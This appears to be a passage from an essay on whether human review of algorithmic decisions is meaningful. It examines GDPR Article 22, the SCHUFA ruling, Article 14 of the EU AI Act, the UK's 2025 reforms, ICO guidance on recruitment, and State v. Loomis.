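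Others might reply that human reviewers can be useful even when they catch few errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price point out that a person in the loop may be there to slow a process down, to treat people with dignity or to give them someone to talk to. These are good reasons to keep people involved, but they don't justify telling the public that reviewers are preventing mistakes. The Pennsylvania hotline supports a stronger reply, because its staff did catch many wrong scores. Green acknowledges that study but thinks most evidence points the other way. His demand for local evidence would let an office like Pennsylvania's keep its reviewers if it could show they still caught errors after the experienced staff had left.

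### When a decision counts as human

The best-known legal test is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law, usually with safeguards such as the right to have a person intervene.

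Article 22 would protect very few people if a click by an employee were enough to stop a decision from counting as "solely" automated. European regulators addressed this in their 2018 guidance, which Green quotes, by saying that human oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In a 2019 post, the ICO added that reviewers must weigh up and interpret a recommendation and should not "routinely" apply it.

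The EU's Court of Justice went further in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time.

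The judgment makes it harder for two organisations to avoid responsibility for an automated decision by dividing it between them. It also means the legally important decision can happen before any employee sees the case. The court did not say exactly how much a lender must rely on a score to be drawing "strongly" on it, so a lender whose staff reject one recommendation in five can't be sure whether it meets that test.

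The EU's AI Act sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used to decide on public benefits. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing. Separate confirmation matters because adding a co-pilot helped little in Skitka's study.

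These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as benefits and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 22 of the GDPR still applies.

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but changed this part of it with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since 5 February 2026, a decision has counted as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the equivalent provision for law enforcement, uses the same words and also requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, the use of automated processing to evaluate a person.

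UK organisations now have more freedom to automate decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026) quotes the ICO describing a change from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. In most other cases, an employer can let software reject applicants if it tells them about the decision and lets them respond, contest it and ask for a person to intervene. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes this later "intervention" from human "involvement" before the decision. The person who intervenes must be able to change the result, but she too could simply approve the software's decision.

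The new law could make organisations more honest about who decides. An office that is allowed to automate a decision openly has less reason to have an employee click "approve" for appearance's sake. But the safeguards for automated decisions take time and money, so the office still has some reason to say that a person decided.

The ICO published its interpretation as a draft on 31 March 2026. According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the draft will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The accompanying report on recruitment gives the example of a manager who sees applicants marked red, amber or green. She has been trained to review them all, but she concentrates on the green ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers the red rejections solely automated, although a person clicked on each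 one. A single hiring process can therefore contain both human and automated decisions.

By the same reasoning, the benefits caseworker's approval would not count as meaningful involvement if she gave it without opening the file, even though she had the authority to refuse. That authority is necessary, but she also has to use her judgement.

### The reviewer's belief and the record of her review

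| Rule | What determines whether a person decided | Part played by the reviewer's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 and guidance | Her authority, her competence and whether she really considered the case | None directly |
| SCHUFA judgment | How strongly the final decision draws on the score | None |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Not defined; the system must allow effective oversight | She must be able to stay aware of automation bias |
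| UK test and draft guidance | Whether she had real influence and used it | None directly |

These rules mostly concern what reviewers can do and what they do. If one caseworker reads every file but believes the system decides, and another only glances at the screen but believes she decides, the law should treat only the first caseworker's decisions as human. Neither would have to correct her mistaken belief. This is reasonable for claimants, because they need someone to consider their case properly, whatever that person later believes about who decided.

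Article 14 comes closest to addressing beliefs, but it concerns automation bias as a general tendency. A caseworker can understand that tendency and still be wrong about who decided a particular case. She might even use it as an excuse, telling herself that nobody could have resisted the recommendation.

A regulator can't see whether someone considered a case and has to rely mainly on records. The ICO advised in 2019 that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and "cannot demonstrate they have genuinely assessed" its outputs. This gives offices a reason to keep evidence, but it could also encourage the empty routines that Patil and colleagues worry about. Staff could reject a few recommendations just to keep the approval rate down. Green objects to treating frequent overrides as a sign of good oversight, since an algorithm that needs them should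 be improved or abandoned.

Sometimes a court relies on what the decision-maker says instead. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a COMPAS risk score when sentencing, as long as it did not determine the sentence. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court "would have imposed the same sentence" without the score. This is a claim about what the judge would have done in a situation that never occurred. It may be true, but most of the analysts in the coin-flip trial would probably have said something similar about the agent's advice. To determine whether a score changed a sentence, an appeal court needs better evidence than the judge's sincere opinion.

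Employers can be as mistaken as individuals about who made a decision. The ICO found that most of those it examined thought their tools only supported decisions, mainly because they believed people were meaningfully involved. The evidence it saw indicated that the tools were making solely automated decisions. Employers had an incentive to believe that people were involved, since this would exempt them from the rules on automated decisions. Some may have been deceiving themselves, but others may have trusted the training manual and never checked what managers did.

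Planting wrong recommendations among a caseworker's cases could address both the record of who decided and the caseworker's own belief about it. A benefits office could ask each caseworker how many she expects to catch, then give the results to both her and the regulator. Neither Article 14 nor the British test specifically requires this.
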